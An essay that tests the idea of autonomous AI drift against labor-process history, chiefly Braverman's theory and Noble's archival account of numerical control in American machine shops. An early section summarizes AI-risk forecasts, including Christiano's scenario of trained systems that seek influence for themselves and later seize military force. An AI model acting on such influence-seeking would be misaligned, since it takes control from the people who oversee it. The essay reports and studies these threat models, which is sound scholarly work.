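# Labor-process histories of automation as an argument against autonomous AI drift

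## The claim of autonomous drift and the labor-process reply

Labor-process history is the study of how people organize and direct work, and especially of who decides how workers do it. Its classic subjects are the factories and offices of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, but it also bears on a current argument about artificial intelligence. Autonomous drift is the claim that technology, or a society run through it, moves in a direction that no person or group chose or can readily change. Some writers on AI risk expect societies to lose control of their course in this way, through many small handovers to machines. Historians of work met similar claims about earlier machines, and they usually responded by finding out who had chosen the machine and why.

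Suppose a warehouse company lets an AI system decide who works which shift. One observer says the company drifted into this, because two competitors had already done it, the company's costs were higher than theirs, and almost any operations director would have signed the same contract. Another observer says the director made a choice and sees the competitors as part of the excuse. This observer points out that the director rejected a scheduling tool that would have left crews in charge of their own rosters, told the vendor what the system should minimize, and ended up with a lower wage bill and fewer people to bargain with.

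### Structural risk

Much of the vocabulary for the first reading comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, by the AI policy scholars Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). They objected to the habit of sorting AI dangers into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Both labels direct attention to the last in a series of causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked analysts to look also at structural risk, which arises from the incentives and relations among actors, not from one actor's malice or one system's fault.

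Their test is a counterfactual. Change the behavior of one person, a careless engineer for instance, and ask whether the chance of harm falls much. If it stays about where it was, the trouble lies in the situation, as with an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope explains more than whatever happened to set it off. Their historical illustration is the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables pressed governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize. The trains ran as their designers meant them to and nobody misused them. (Historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge.)

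AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. If better data processing let one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, even a government with purely defensive aims would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis. The situation can also shape the AI, as in their example of a fatal crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

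Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain this case by career and market pressures, which were real. A labor historian would begin the same story with the engineers who turned off a brake and the executive who had the power to close their unit. The disagreement comes partly from the word "structural". Commenting on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said the word suggests to him a problem for which no specific person or organization was at fault. He noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

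### Two accounts of gradual loss

Structural risk is only a category, but *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) offers a forecast. Christiano set out to replace the stereotype of a malicious machine that surprises its makers. He observed that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure over short periods. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob find out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because the helper has no quick way to measure success. Machine learning searches huge numbers of strategies for whatever scores best, so it widens the gap between the two kinds of task.

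Institutions already rely on measurable proxies for what people want from them, such as profit for value to customers or the number of complaints for the quality of policing. Strong enough optimization improves the proxy without serving the goal. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. For a while people notice and repair the measures, but eventually the repairs become too complicated for human reasoning, and people hand those over to AI as well. A state that slows this process falls behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, which is why Christiano called this "going out with a whimper."

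In the second, more violent half of Christiano's story, training may produce systems that seek influence for themselves. Such systems would score well as long as good scores brought them more influence. A war or a cyberattack could then set off a cascade of failures from which people could not recover. Only the first half resembles drift, and it includes a concession that Christiano's critics can use. He wrote that, in the short term, the forces taking control away from people do not look so different from corporate lobbying against the public interest.

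Christiano told the story as an account of what happens if people fail to build AI systems that try to do what their users want. In the discussion beneath it, he said his median expectation was that people would succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. "Slow" is also not quite the right word for the failure he described. When the commenter Carl Shulman complained that the wording hid the later seizure of military force by AI systems, Christiano agreed that he had miscommunicated the end state. He said he had focused on the earlier stage because it held the last chances to act, and added that this stage could look pretty brief to an onlooker.

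Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, turned this kind of story into an argument about institutions. Gradual disempowerment is their name for a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. They observe that these systems serve human wants fairly well at present, although nothing guarantees that they will. People steer them partly by explicit acts such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Less visibly, institutions have also had to look after people because they could not run without them, and the argument depends on this.

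Firms produce what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money, and they have money mainly because firms need their work. Labor has received around 60 percent of United States output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of that output. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in tracing more inclusive and responsive states to that need. Even a dictator needs human guards, who can refuse an order. Culture fits this pattern more loosely, but an ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them.

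AI then removes this need. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complicated ones. A system that can do nearly all cognitive work leaves them nowhere to move. Wages stop being households' main source of income, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. The nearest thing to evidence for this step is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue. Such governments tax their people less and depend on them less, and their citizens take less part in politics. The comparison is suggestive but partial, since an oil state still employs human police. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has ever seen a society whose institutions could do without people.

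They argue that competition would lead people to allow this drift. A firm that insists on strict human oversight will decide more slowly and at greater cost than a rival that delegates decisions to AI, and may become uncompetitive. A government that relies on human officers and analysts faces the same problem when competing with other governments. In this process, generally called competitive selection, actors who decline an advantageous technology eventually lose ground to those who adopt it, whatever either would prefer.

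People also can't count on one institution to protect them from another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and shares the proceeds among citizens who no longer earn wages. The citizens can eat, but the government no longer needs their taxes and now has economic leverage over them. They depend for protection on the state, which is under pressures of its own. Meanwhile, companies made rich by AI can spend their wealth to change laws and public opinion in their favor. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could become permanent and even end in human extinction.

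This does not require any AI system to disobey, scheme or seize power. Each system may carry out its instructions while the whole moves away from what people want. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that much of the economic debate concerns AI concentrating power among a small group of humans, but they ask readers to consider also that a great deal of power might pass to AI systems, at the expense of humans generally. Still, the first item in their list of incentives already at work involves identifiable companies, the AI companies that oppose regulation for the sake of future profits.

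### Braverman's theory of the labor process

The labor-process tradition, which would insist on naming the people who make decisions about automation, descends from Harry Braverman. He apprenticed as a coppersmith at the Brooklyn naval shipyard in 1937, later worked in steel layout and fitting in Ohio, and ended his career as director of a socialist publishing house. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Braverman set out to explain why commentators kept saying that modern work demanded ever more skill while so many workers found it mindless.

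He was writing against an orthodoxy in the sociology of work. After 1945, much of the field came close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops along its own path and that social arrangements follow from it. In his introduction to the 1998 edition, John Bellamy Foster takes as typical *Industrialism and Industrial Man* (1960), which held that industrial society must always divide people into managers and managed. The sociologist Robert Blauner explained technical change in a factory by the state of science and engineering, the nature of the product and the firm's resources, and did not include conflict between employers and workers. Determinism overlaps with autonomous drift but is a different claim, since Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on competition among firms and states and do not need to assume that machines have an inner logic.

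Braverman started with the employment contract, which gives the employer a worker's time, or in Braverman's terms, following Marx, "the power to labor over an agreed period of time," rather than a fixed amount of work. How much work gets done in that time depends on the worker's knowledge and goodwill, the equipment, and the supervision. Early capitalists tried to avoid this uncertainty by buying finished work. They sent materials out to cottages or paid subcontractors who hired their own crews (some in the British coal mines had 150 men under them). These arrangements fixed the price of each piece, but materials went missing, quality varied, and the buyer could not change how anyone did the job. So employers gathered workers under one roof, where they could set the hours, and then found that the workers still knew more about the job than their employers did.

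When Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management," became a gang boss at the Midvale steel works in Philadelphia, he estimated that the machinists had agreed among themselves to produce about a third of what they could. He told them they had good reason, since under piece rates a man who produced more soon had his rate cut. He still spent two or three years fighting them. He trained laborers to replace them, halved the newcomers' rates when they sided with the old hands, and fined men for broken machines regardless of who was to blame. He won, but concluded that discipline alone would never be enough. He wrote that his men's combined knowledge was certainly ten times his own.

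Taylor's remedy was for managers to collect what craftsmen knew about a job, reduce it to rules, and plan the work in an office away from the shop floor. Managers would then tell each worker what to do, how to do it and how long to take. For machining metal, Taylor worked with twelve variables, including the hardness of the metal, the depth of the cut and the shape of the tool, and ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests over twenty-six years. The results were built into a special slide rule that the office could use to find the best settings, which machinists had to follow instead of using their own judgment.

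Braverman called the general principle the separation of conception from execution, in which managers and engineers plan the work and workers only carry it out. Unlike spiders building webs, people can divide work this way because one person can carry out another's plan. Taylor's reasons for the division were partly practical. He told a committee of Congress that workers had brains enough to develop a science of their own work but lacked the time and money. He had been blunter in an earlier book, writing that the system would reach its full possibilities only when men "of smaller calibre and attainments," and therefore cheaper, ran almost all the machines.

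This episode is hard for determinists to explain because equipment played almost no part in it. Braverman considered Taylor a major figure in the history of management but a minor one in the history of technology. Taylor wanted to control labor whatever the technology. His most famous demonstration, at the Bethlehem Steel Company, involved no machine. Men carried 92-pound bars of pig iron up a plank into railway cars. By Taylor's account, they had each been loading about 12½ long tons a day for $1.15. A supervisor with a watch then told a man Taylor called Schmidt exactly when to lift and when to rest, and Schmidt loaded 47½ tons for $1.85. His pay rose by about 60 percent while his output nearly quadrupled, so the labor cost of a ton fell from about 9 cents to about 4. These figures come from Taylor, who was promoting the method, and Braverman regarded most of his "experiments" as exaggerated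 demonstrations. Taylor also admitted that only about one man in eight on the gang could keep up the pace.

Employers can also save on wages by dividing work. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early calculating machines, noted in 1832 that a worker who does a whole job must have the skill for its hardest part, and that the employer pays for that skill during the easy parts too. Braverman gave the example of American meatpacking, where managers had sorted the men into more than thirty specialties at twenty rates of pay, from 16 to 50 cents an hour. Suppose a job takes ten hours, one of which needs a 50-cent man, while a 20-cent man can do the other nine. If one all-round butcher does everything at the top rate, the labor costs $5.00. Dividing the job reduces that to 50 cents plus nine times 20 cents, or $2.30, even though nobody works faster. In general, the undivided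 job costs its total hours multiplied by the highest wage any part requires, and the divided job costs the sum of each part's hours multiplied by that part's own wage. The saving grows with the spread of wages and with the share of the work that is easy.

Braverman predicted that work would polarize, with special knowledge reserved for relatively few people and a mass of simple labor below them. He did not claim that every job loses skill. Deskilling can mean a fall in the skill a job requires or in the skill a worker holds. He expected the first for most jobs that managers divided, and the second to follow as fewer people learned a whole trade. But he also wrote that capitalism creates new skills and occupations to suit its needs. For example, the planning office needs staff to work out each operation on paper before it happens on the floor.

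Braverman also did not think employers were free to do otherwise. He wrote that the labor market enforces Babbage's principle on the capitalists themselves, and when some firms drove their men at Taylor's pace, others had to follow. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026), a survey of the theory for designers of computer systems, describes the later consensus similarly, saying that the need for control comes from the pursuit of profit and does not require an abstract wish to dominate anyone. Anyone who quotes Braverman against the drift account is therefore quoting a writer who saw competition as a major cause.

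The book's influence is disputed. Foster reports about 500 scholarly citations for 1976 to 1980 and almost as many for 1992 to 1996, while Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) complains that mainstream historians of capitalism have ignored it and that many sociologists of labor have dismissed it. Those who did engage with it have persistently criticized Braverman for leaving out workers' resistance. Historians of automation took from him the question of who will know how the work gets done once a new machine is running, and who wanted it that way.

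### The reply to drift as an argument

Applied to AI, the labor-process answer to drift has five steps.

1. **Several workable technical paths existed.** When firms automated a job in the past, engineers had more than one way of doing it, and the losing designs were practical ones. The usual exhibit is the automation of machine tools, whose history David Noble told in *Forces of Production* (1984). If only one design could have worked, there was no choice for anyone to explain.

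2. **Managerial power explains which path firms took.** Managerial control is managers' power to set the method, pace and output of work without depending on workers' consent or knowledge. On this view firms preferred the designs that increased it, sometimes at a cost in money or performance. Behind the choice stood identifiable interests, meaning the aims of particular people or groups who chose the technology, benefited from it and can be named. To establish this step a historian has to do more than show that managers came out ahead. The evidence must also show that the rejected design did not lose simply because it was worse or dearer.

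3. **AI deployment is alike.** Employers buy AI systems as they bought earlier machinery, to cheapen labor and to move knowledge of the work out of workers' heads. Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* puts intelligent machines in a line that begins with Babbage's difference engine and passes through the period when large firms systematically took knowledge of the labor process away from workers. A reassessment of Braverman in New Labor Forum likewise holds that the combination of management and technology he identified has become more oppressive under platform capitalism, in which companies organize work through apps and websites. Resemblance to the past is an empirical claim, though, and it takes observation of actual workplaces to bear it out.

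4. **So AI does not drift.** If people with recognizable aims chose each deployment and could have chosen another, then no direction emerged that nobody picked. Talk of drift is on this view a mistake with political uses, because it makes decisions look like weather. Qin and Cheon object on these grounds to policy visions of the "future of work" that present AI and automation as inevitable and benevolent, and whose proponents seldom ask how employers extract labor through the new systems.

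5. **So the risk is one of concentrated power.** Power concentration is a shift of economic, political or military power to a small group of people at the expense of the rest. If owners and managers direct AI for their own ends, the danger is that they will gain too much by it, and the thing to do is to restrain them: through unions and bargaining over new systems, through competition law, or through public control of what firms may automate. Someone who accepts the drift account would expect such measures to fail wherever a less restrained rival can take over the business, and would look first for agreements that bind all the competitors at once.

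## Archival evidence on numerical control in American machine shops

The first two steps of that reply, about rival designs and managers' reasons for choosing between them, rest mainly on the history of American machine tools after the Second World War. The historian David Noble told it first in an essay, *Social Choice in Machine Design* (Noble, 1979), and then at length in *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011), first published in 1984. He used MIT's archives, an inventor's diary and private files, patents, trade journals, and interviews with engineers who had built the machines. The Air Force had paid for much of the machines' development, but vital parts of its records no longer existed when Noble began his research. He openly meant the book as a contribution to the labor movement, and wanted to show in detail how people with power had settled the design of a technology that others thought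 was inevitable.

### Machining by hand and by recording

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts surplus metal from a workpiece until it has the right shape, size and finish. The machinist reads the blueprint, clamps the metal in place, sets the cutting speed and how fast the tool advances, and steers the machine with cranks and levers. The work needs constant correction. A casting that seems rigid bends in the clamp and springs back on release, so a flat cut comes out curved. Cutters wear down until a slot is half a thousandth of an inch too small. Machinists catch these problems by sight, sound and touch, and by stopping to measure.

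By 1945 manufacturers could already automate much of this work if they wanted thousands of identical parts. They built machines for a single job, or fitted ordinary ones with jigs and fixtures, which guide the tool and hold the metal so that a less skilled operator can do the cutting. But most metalworking consisted of short runs, for which such equipment cost too much. Tracer machines helped a little. As in a key-copying machine, a stylus followed a template while a cutter made the same contour in metal. But a skilled worker still had to make a template for each contour, and templates wore out. Engineers wanted a general-purpose machine that would run from stored instructions, so that they could change the product by changing only the instructions.

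In record-playback, a machinist made the first part in the usual way while the equipment recorded the machine's movements as electrical signals on magnetic tape. When an operator played the tape back, motors repeated the movements and cut another copy of the part. Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, two young engineers at General Electric in Schenectady, New York, began work on such a system in 1946 and demonstrated it in 1947. It could reproduce movements to within a thousandth of an inch, comparable to the tracer machines then on sale. Its designers also planned to remove the pauses in which the machinist had measured the part or checked the blueprint, and to correct any mistakes by re-recording.

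Leif Eric de Neergaard, who had applied for a patent on the idea in 1945, developed a second version at the Gisholt Machine Tool Company in Wisconsin. Noble's essay dates the Gisholt system to 1946–47, like General Electric's, but in the book he writes that de Neergaard joined the company only in 1950 and completed a prototype two years later. De Neergaard's assistant, Hans Trechsel, added a console where machinists could enter a job with dials and buttons, away from the machine, so that expensive equipment did not stand idle while somebody made a tape.

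The first advantage these inventors advertised was that a few outstanding machinists could make the tapes and cheaper operators could run everything else. None of the inventors set out to protect machinists. But every new or changed part needed a new tape, so firms that used record-playback would still have needed people who could make a part by hand, and a union could have argued that making the tapes was its members' work.

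### Numerical control

With numerical control (NC), the instructions came from an office. A programmer turned the blueprint into a mathematical description of the part, then into the cutter's path, and then into hundreds or thousands of commands, coded as numbers on a tape. The machine's controls converted the numbers into signals for its motors. Nobody had to cut the part first, but the programmer had to foresee every movement and put into figures what a machinist did by feel. Noble compared the two methods with two older machines. For the Jacquard loom, someone drew the pattern on graph paper and then punched the cards that controlled the weaving, whereas the best player pianos replayed a roll that recorded a pianist's performance.

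The idea of numerical control came from John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades. To make templates for the blades, his firm used a computer to calculate where to drill a series of holes, which workers then filed into a smooth contour. Parsons thought of using the figures to position the drill directly, and then of milling in three dimensions the same way. He sold the idea to the Air Force in 1949 and hired MIT's Servomechanisms Laboratory, which had experience controlling guns automatically, to do most of the research. By 1951 he had lost his place in the project. MIT demonstrated its milling machine in September 1952.

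The Air Force was interested in numerical control because its new fighters needed wing sections with the stiffening ribs and skin cut from a single piece of metal to very fine tolerances, which was slow and expensive with conventional machining. Some of these parts required control of up to five axes at once, three of travel and two of rotation. Noble argued that even this need followed from the Air Force's decision to build heavily equipped planes with small engines, which meant saving weight in the structure. The Soviet Air Force chose larger engines and simpler planes. At the end of the 1950s, the engine of a MiG-19 gave a thrust of 0.70 times the plane's weight, compared with 0.38 for the American F-86.

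Some of the book's best evidence concerns a 1951 dispute within the project. Thomas Edwards, an engineer with long experience in metalworking, supervised the MIT contract for the Air Force. He reported that recording was likely to be much cheaper than calculation, because making the first part produced the tape and no fast computer was needed. MIT's method required about 15,000 commands a minute. Edwards thought numerical commands were better suited to jobs that needed a hundred or fewer, such as inspection, and he complained that MIT was not comparing the two methods objectively.

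William Pease, who directed the project at MIT, thought this criticism premature, since nobody had yet properly studied how to prepare tapes. He had also written to Edwards's superior, proposing to look for other manufacturing problems that digital techniques could solve. The Air Force was already paying for Whirlwind, MIT's early digital computer, and had put a good deal of money into NC. It stayed with MIT, and Edwards eventually left in frustration. Edwards and Pease wrote these letters and reports at the time, so the evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The documents show that an informed person inside the sponsoring organization considered record-playback the better option. But in the passages that Noble quotes, the two men argue about cost, computers and tape, and neither mentions the power of machinists.

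### The Air Force as customer

After the demonstration, hardly anyone bought the new machine. Jack Rosenberg, who designed a commercial NC system, recalled that MIT's work from 1952 to 1955 "convinced no aerospace company to risk their own funds". Noble found only one machine builder, Giddings and Lewis, that was interested enough to invest its own money.

Air Force officials then found another way to spread NC. They had planned to stockpile tracer-controlled machines for the next war, but in 1955 the promoters of NC had the specifications changed and arranged to install the machines in contractors' factories instead. The Air Force ordered 63 new machines and the conversion of 42 it already owned, 105 in all, when only about three NC systems existed. It paid for installation and maintenance, and for contractors to learn to use the machines. Between 1949 and 1959 the military spent at least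 $62 million on developing NC and transferring it to industry, according to an estimate by Rosenberg that Noble cites. With a guaranteed market, the machine-tool industry increased its research and development spending eightfold between 1951 and 1957. Its firms competed to meet the Air Force's performance requirements and had little reason to make cheap machines.

The first numerically controlled machines in factories performed badly. In 1959 they were out of action about 80 percent of the time, partly because they broke down and partly because programmers could not supply enough tapes. A firm spending its own money might well have given up, but the Air Force's contractors could afford to continue, which gave engineers years to fix the faults. Record-playback never got that time. General Electric moved Holmes to other work around 1950, probably, he thought, to stop him from spending more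 money on it. Because only numerical control had a sponsor willing to pay for its failures, its survival does not show that it was the better method, and nobody can show that record-playback would have succeeded with equal support.

### APT and the firms it excluded

Preparing the tapes proved harder than controlling the machine. Graduate students wrote the first programs by hand, and in 1955 the laboratory warned the Air Force that on some jobs the cost of programming would cancel out the machine's savings. MIT's engineers then tried a library of computer routines, each for a particular kind of surface. In 1956 Douglas Ross, a mathematician who admitted he knew very little about cutting metal, replaced the library with a more general system called APT, for Automatically Programmed Tools. APT treated every job as moving a cutter through space. The programmer described the part and the cutter's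 path in a special language, a large computer calculated the cutter's positions, and another program, the postprocessor, translated them into code for a particular machine tool.

In 1957 nineteen aircraft firms began a joint effort to develop APT, with Air Force money and MIT as coordinator. Ross estimated that more than forty programming languages were then in use, and a tape that ran one company's machine was useless on another's. The Air Force wanted to be able to move production between factories in an emergency, and its contracts required firms to subcontract part of their work. Many of the companies were still reluctant to adopt APT. Boeing, for example, preferred its own library of routines, which was simpler and already worked. Senior managers, whose firms depended on Air Force contracts, overrode their programmers and enforced the use of APT. Ross later conceded that it remained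 "erratic and unreliable" for a long time.

APT, a programming system general enough to control five axes, was more than most workshops could manage. It needed one of the largest computers then available, and at first all its programmers were professional mathematicians. Firms could join the group that developed it if they paid a large fee and had access to a suitable computer, and the members kept new versions largely to themselves. Programmers had to sign for the manuals and could not take them out of the plant. When the electronics company Ferranti asked for the notes from MIT's APT course, its request was refused. The government then began to require APT in its contracts, so a machine shop without it could lose military work it was otherwise able to do.

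Simpler languages existed. One of them, NUFORM, from the software company A. S. Thomas, Inc., required only numerical input and no large computer. In 1974 the Numerical Control Society compared the available languages for the Army and found NUFORM the easiest to learn. The same parts took between a third and a half as long as in APT. The company had already offered to put NUFORM in the public domain if the government would support its development, but the Defense Department declined. The company's founder also told Noble that he had lost contracts despite bidding lower. This is a competitor's complaint, but the Society's comparison makes it easier to believe.

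Witnesses told a Senate committee in 1971 that 95 percent of small businesses in the industry did not own a single numerical control (NC) machine. Two years later, shops with fewer than a hundred employees made up 83 percent of metalworking firms but owned 22 percent of the NC equipment. Price was not the only obstacle. From 1966 a federal program lent small firms up to 85 percent of the cost with only the machine as security, but it made only 66 loans in three years. The APT programming language was also only part of the explanation, since most small shops needed only simple drilling and straight cuts, which didn't require it. Recession, unreliable machines and a shortage of trained staff also discouraged small shops from adopting NC.

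Noble gives no evidence that anyone at the Air Force or MIT set out to harm small firms. The planners wrote a standard for a customer who wanted five-axis machining and interchangeable tapes, which excluded other users as a by-product. Historians can therefore name the people who chose APT and say what they gained, even if none of them chose all of its consequences.

### The evidence of motive

Noble starts his case about managers with the strikes at General Electric. In January 1946 the United Electrical Workers, whose leaders included many machinists, closed the company's plants across the country. In Schenectady, where the union had fifteen thousand members, strikers kept engineers out of the works for weeks. The company eventually conceded a raise of 18½ cents an hour. One of its executives, Lemuel Boulware, reportedly told other managers that employees had come to believe they were in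 the driver's seat and that this must never happen again. Disputes over faster machines and cuts in piece rates continued in Schenectady into the 1950s, many of them in the Industrial Control Division, where Holmes worked.

This helps explain why General Electric wanted machines that needed fewer machinists, but it does not explain the choice between the two designs, because the project that started in Schenectady after the strike was record-playback.

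Secrecy toward the unions is also ambiguous evidence. Holmes's team did all the machining for its experiments and did not tell the union about them. Parsons kept his project secret from the United Auto Workers in his own plant. But companies commonly keep unfinished inventions secret, and Holmes recalled that workers had little chance to react because the system never reached the shop floor.

In interviews, several people at General Electric remembered a joke by an engineer from a machine-tool company, who wanted the machine to "do what I say, not what I do". They took him to mean that a machine should obey management instead of copying a worker. Earl Troup, who worked between the company's researchers and its sales staff, explained that record-playback let the machinist control speeds, number of cuts and output, while NC gave that control to management. "And why shouldn't we have control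 over it?" he asked. John Dutcher, a consulting engineer, recalled that Bethlehem Steel had requested an automatic grinding machine and complained that its operators finished a set number of rolls a day, say eight, no matter what.

These men were well placed to know and saw nothing to hide, but they were speaking about thirty years after the events, and their colleagues gave other explanations. Holmes thought that customers had seen an unfinished product. The system contained about two hundred electronic tubes, the engineers had trouble stopping and restarting a recording without losing synchronization, and errors in the template and in the recording both ended up in the finished part. His superior, Harry Palmer, blamed the marketing. General Electric sold controls only to companies that built machine tools, so the workshops that might have wanted record-playback never heard of it. Noble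 reports all this in his chapter "The Road Not Taken" but concludes that the main obstacle was the idea of depending on machinists. The testimony supports that as one reason among several but offers no obvious way to rank them.

An episode at Ford comes closer to separating management's desire for control from its desire to cut costs. In the late 1960s Ralph Kuhn, a supervisor in the company's tool and die shop in Dearborn, Michigan, thought Ford's own computer language made NC programming needlessly expensive. He spent a few hours teaching two machinists a simpler method, and they programmed three typical parts with a desk calculator and a tape punch. The programming office did the same parts by computer. The machinists' method cost a fifth as much and took a quarter of the time. For the next year and a half the shop used it for all its straight-cut NC milling. As contract negotiations approached,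 the union insisted that its members keep doing the programming. Ford refused and ordered Kuhn to return to the computer method.

In 1972 he tried a method closer to record-playback for more complicated shapes, tracing a model with an inspection device to produce the tape. Making the tape for one part, a window regulator, took ten minutes, when it could take days in the programming office, but Ford stopped this method as well.

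If Kuhn was right, the rejected methods worked and were cheaper, and the company gave up the first of them just as it threatened to strengthen the union. The argument needs evidence of this kind, but both the figures and the explanation come from Kuhn, an interested party who still maintained in 1982 that his opponents had been wrong for twenty years. He also gave Noble another explanation, that Ford had spent millions on its language and nobody wanted to admit the mistake. A company can persist with a bad investment for that reason with or without a union.

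### Military demand, managerial control and engineering ideology

Noble does not attribute NC to managers alone. He describes three groups whose preferences happened to fit together:

- The Air Force wanted extreme performance, uniform equipment and central command, and worried little about cost.
- Managers wanted to decide how fast and by what method the work was done.
- Engineers liked formal, mathematical solutions and regarded human judgment mainly as a source of error.

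Frank Stulen, who worked with Parsons, remembered MIT's engineers saying that they would rather have law students run the machine than trained machinists, who would distrust the numbers and tinker instead of following instructions. In their final report, the MIT engineers wrote that an operator "does not need to rate higher than junior machinist". In the essay, Noble had attributed such attitudes to employers' distrust of labor. The book presents the engineers as more independent, with careers to make and a new computer to find uses for.

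It is hard to know how much each group contributed, but two facts suggest that the managers' wish for control was weaker than it sounds in the interviews. First, aircraft companies knew about NC from 1952 but would not pay for it, and they accepted it only when the Air Force paid. Second, record-playback succeeded in robotics. A worker taught the Unimate, the first industrial robot, by guiding its arm through a task while the machine recorded the motion. Joseph Engelberger, whose company made it, had discussed numerical control with MIT's engineers in 1959 and found it prohibitively expensive. Managers often objected that workers would teach the robots to go slowly, but General Motors bought one anyway in 1961. It is reasonable to infer that employers preferred machines they could program from the office, but that most would pay only so much for them.

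Noble would have rejected this framing because he thought control had become an end in itself for managers, apart from any profit it brought. In an interview with the Multinational Monitor (1984), he cited as revealing a study of metalworking in which direct labor made up about 10 percent of production costs, while about 80 percent of the engineering effort went into reducing that 10 percent. But wages are only part of what a machinist's pace costs an employer. An operator who holds output to eight rolls a day also leaves an expensive grinding machine idle and delays orders. Braverman's followers, who trace the need for control to the pursuit of profit, would not find the figures surprising.

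Noble observed in a footnote to the essay that a machine that stops workers from restricting output looks the same on a balance sheet as one that raises output directly. He wanted historians to distinguish the two, because otherwise conflict at work gets treated as just another cost. The point is fair, but it means that historians can't tell from accounts alone which of the two a company was paying for.

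Noble had few accounts to examine because companies rarely checked whether an NC machine had paid for itself. Whoever wanted the machine usually wrote the justification for buying it, and one department's savings could be another's hidden costs. Noble used this lack of data to attack the assumption that NC must have won because it was more profitable, but it also leaves him unable to prove that NC was less profitable, except in episodes like the one at Ford.

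Noble's most important technical concession is that record-playback could not handle machining along four or five axes, because no machinist could perform the movements to be recorded. This explains part of the Air Force's preference for numerical control, though perhaps not a large part. Of the 105 machines it ordered, five had five axes and the other hundred had three. General Electric's engineers maintained that record-playback could handle three axes, although they demonstrated it only on a two-axis lathe. Noble may have conceded too much. In 1951 Lockheed asked for a five-axis machine to cut wing skins, and Giddings and Lewis won the contract with a proposal for record-playback. Giddings and Lewis then decided to generate the tapes by computer, so nobody found out whether the original plan would have worked.

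### How other historians received the book

*David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary essay in the journal *Technology and Culture*, describes the book's reception as polarized. The journalist James Fallows called it convincing social history, and the historian Carroll Pursell predicted that it would become a classic. Merritt Roe Smith, a historian of early American arms manufacture, admired the research but complained that Noble neglected basic chronology and disregarded economic explanations of innovation in favor of social and political ones. The complaint about economics is justified in that Noble distrusted cost figures but seldom replaced them, because he could rarely obtain better ones.

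David Brody reviewed the book harshly in Science. He was a historian of steelworkers who shared Noble's interest in workers' control of the shop floor, so his criticism can't be dismissed as a defense of management. He pointed out that the military and corporations wanted different things, and thought Noble's dogmatism hurt his own thesis. From 1952 to 1955, the Air Force promoted NC but the aircraft companies would not buy it, which supports Brody's first point. If the money came from a government preparing for war, NC is weaker evidence about what employers choose when they spend their own.

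Most of the book's account of MIT comes from the institute's archives and from people who had worked there, but Noble selected the material and had his own quarrel with MIT. It denied him tenure, and he said that it had dismissed him for writing the book. Frank Reintjes, who directed the laboratory during part of the numerical control project, published his own history in 1991.

In an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books in December 1984, Fallows called Noble's history masterful but its conclusion overstated, because he was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers and takes away their skill. He was replying to B. Kuttner, the president of Computer Tool and Die Systems, who argued that Noble had studied the wrong factories. Kuttner said that about 90 percent of NC machines were in job shops, small businesses that make varied parts in batches, and that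 an owner with ten employees hardly represents capitalism at large. Fallows cited a 1983 survey in which plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 percent of the NC equipment. Smaller plants therefore had about 40 percent, up from 22 percent ten years earlier. Kuttner's figure was too high, but small firms had clearly begun to buy NC machines.

### Cheaper machines from Japan

By then American shops could buy much simpler NC machines, many of them from Japan. MIT had built its controls around feedback, so the machine constantly measured the position of its moving parts and corrected any error. A cheaper design used step motors, which turn by a small fixed amount at each electrical pulse, so the controls could count pulses instead of measuring position. Albert Gallatin Thomas, an independent inventor from Virginia, had developed such a system around 1950, along with an inexpensive device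 for making tapes. He had little money and no military backing, and he never found a company that could sell the system. American manufacturers followed MIT's precedent, but by 1972, 90 percent of Japanese NC machines used the simpler design.

In 1973 the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc produced more NC machines for the commercial market than all American builders combined. West German firms had also concentrated on commercial customers, partly because American military contracts and the APT program were closed to them. By 1978 the United States imported more machine tools than it exported, and a third of the imports came from Japan.

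Noble put most of this in footnotes, but it is better evidence than record-playback that NC could have taken another form, because customers bought these machines in large numbers. Air Force money had let American builders neglect the commercial market, and foreign firms took a good part of it from them within about twenty years. Air Force spending delayed this competitive selection, which was then fairly quick and favored the design that more firms could afford.

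The low-priced Japanese machines were still numerically controlled, and their price did not determine who would write the programs. In some large American plants, managers locked the controls so that operators could not edit the programs. Kuttner, who knew the small shops, wrote that he had never seen the new technology introduced successfully unless an experienced machinist was in charge of it.

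## Archival evidence from spinning, iron founding and telephone exchanges

The Air Force paid for the aircraft companies to adopt numerical control, but cotton masters in Lancashire, a farm machinery maker in Chicago and the telephone company AT&T paid for their own machines. Some evidence survives of why they wanted them.

### The self-acting mule

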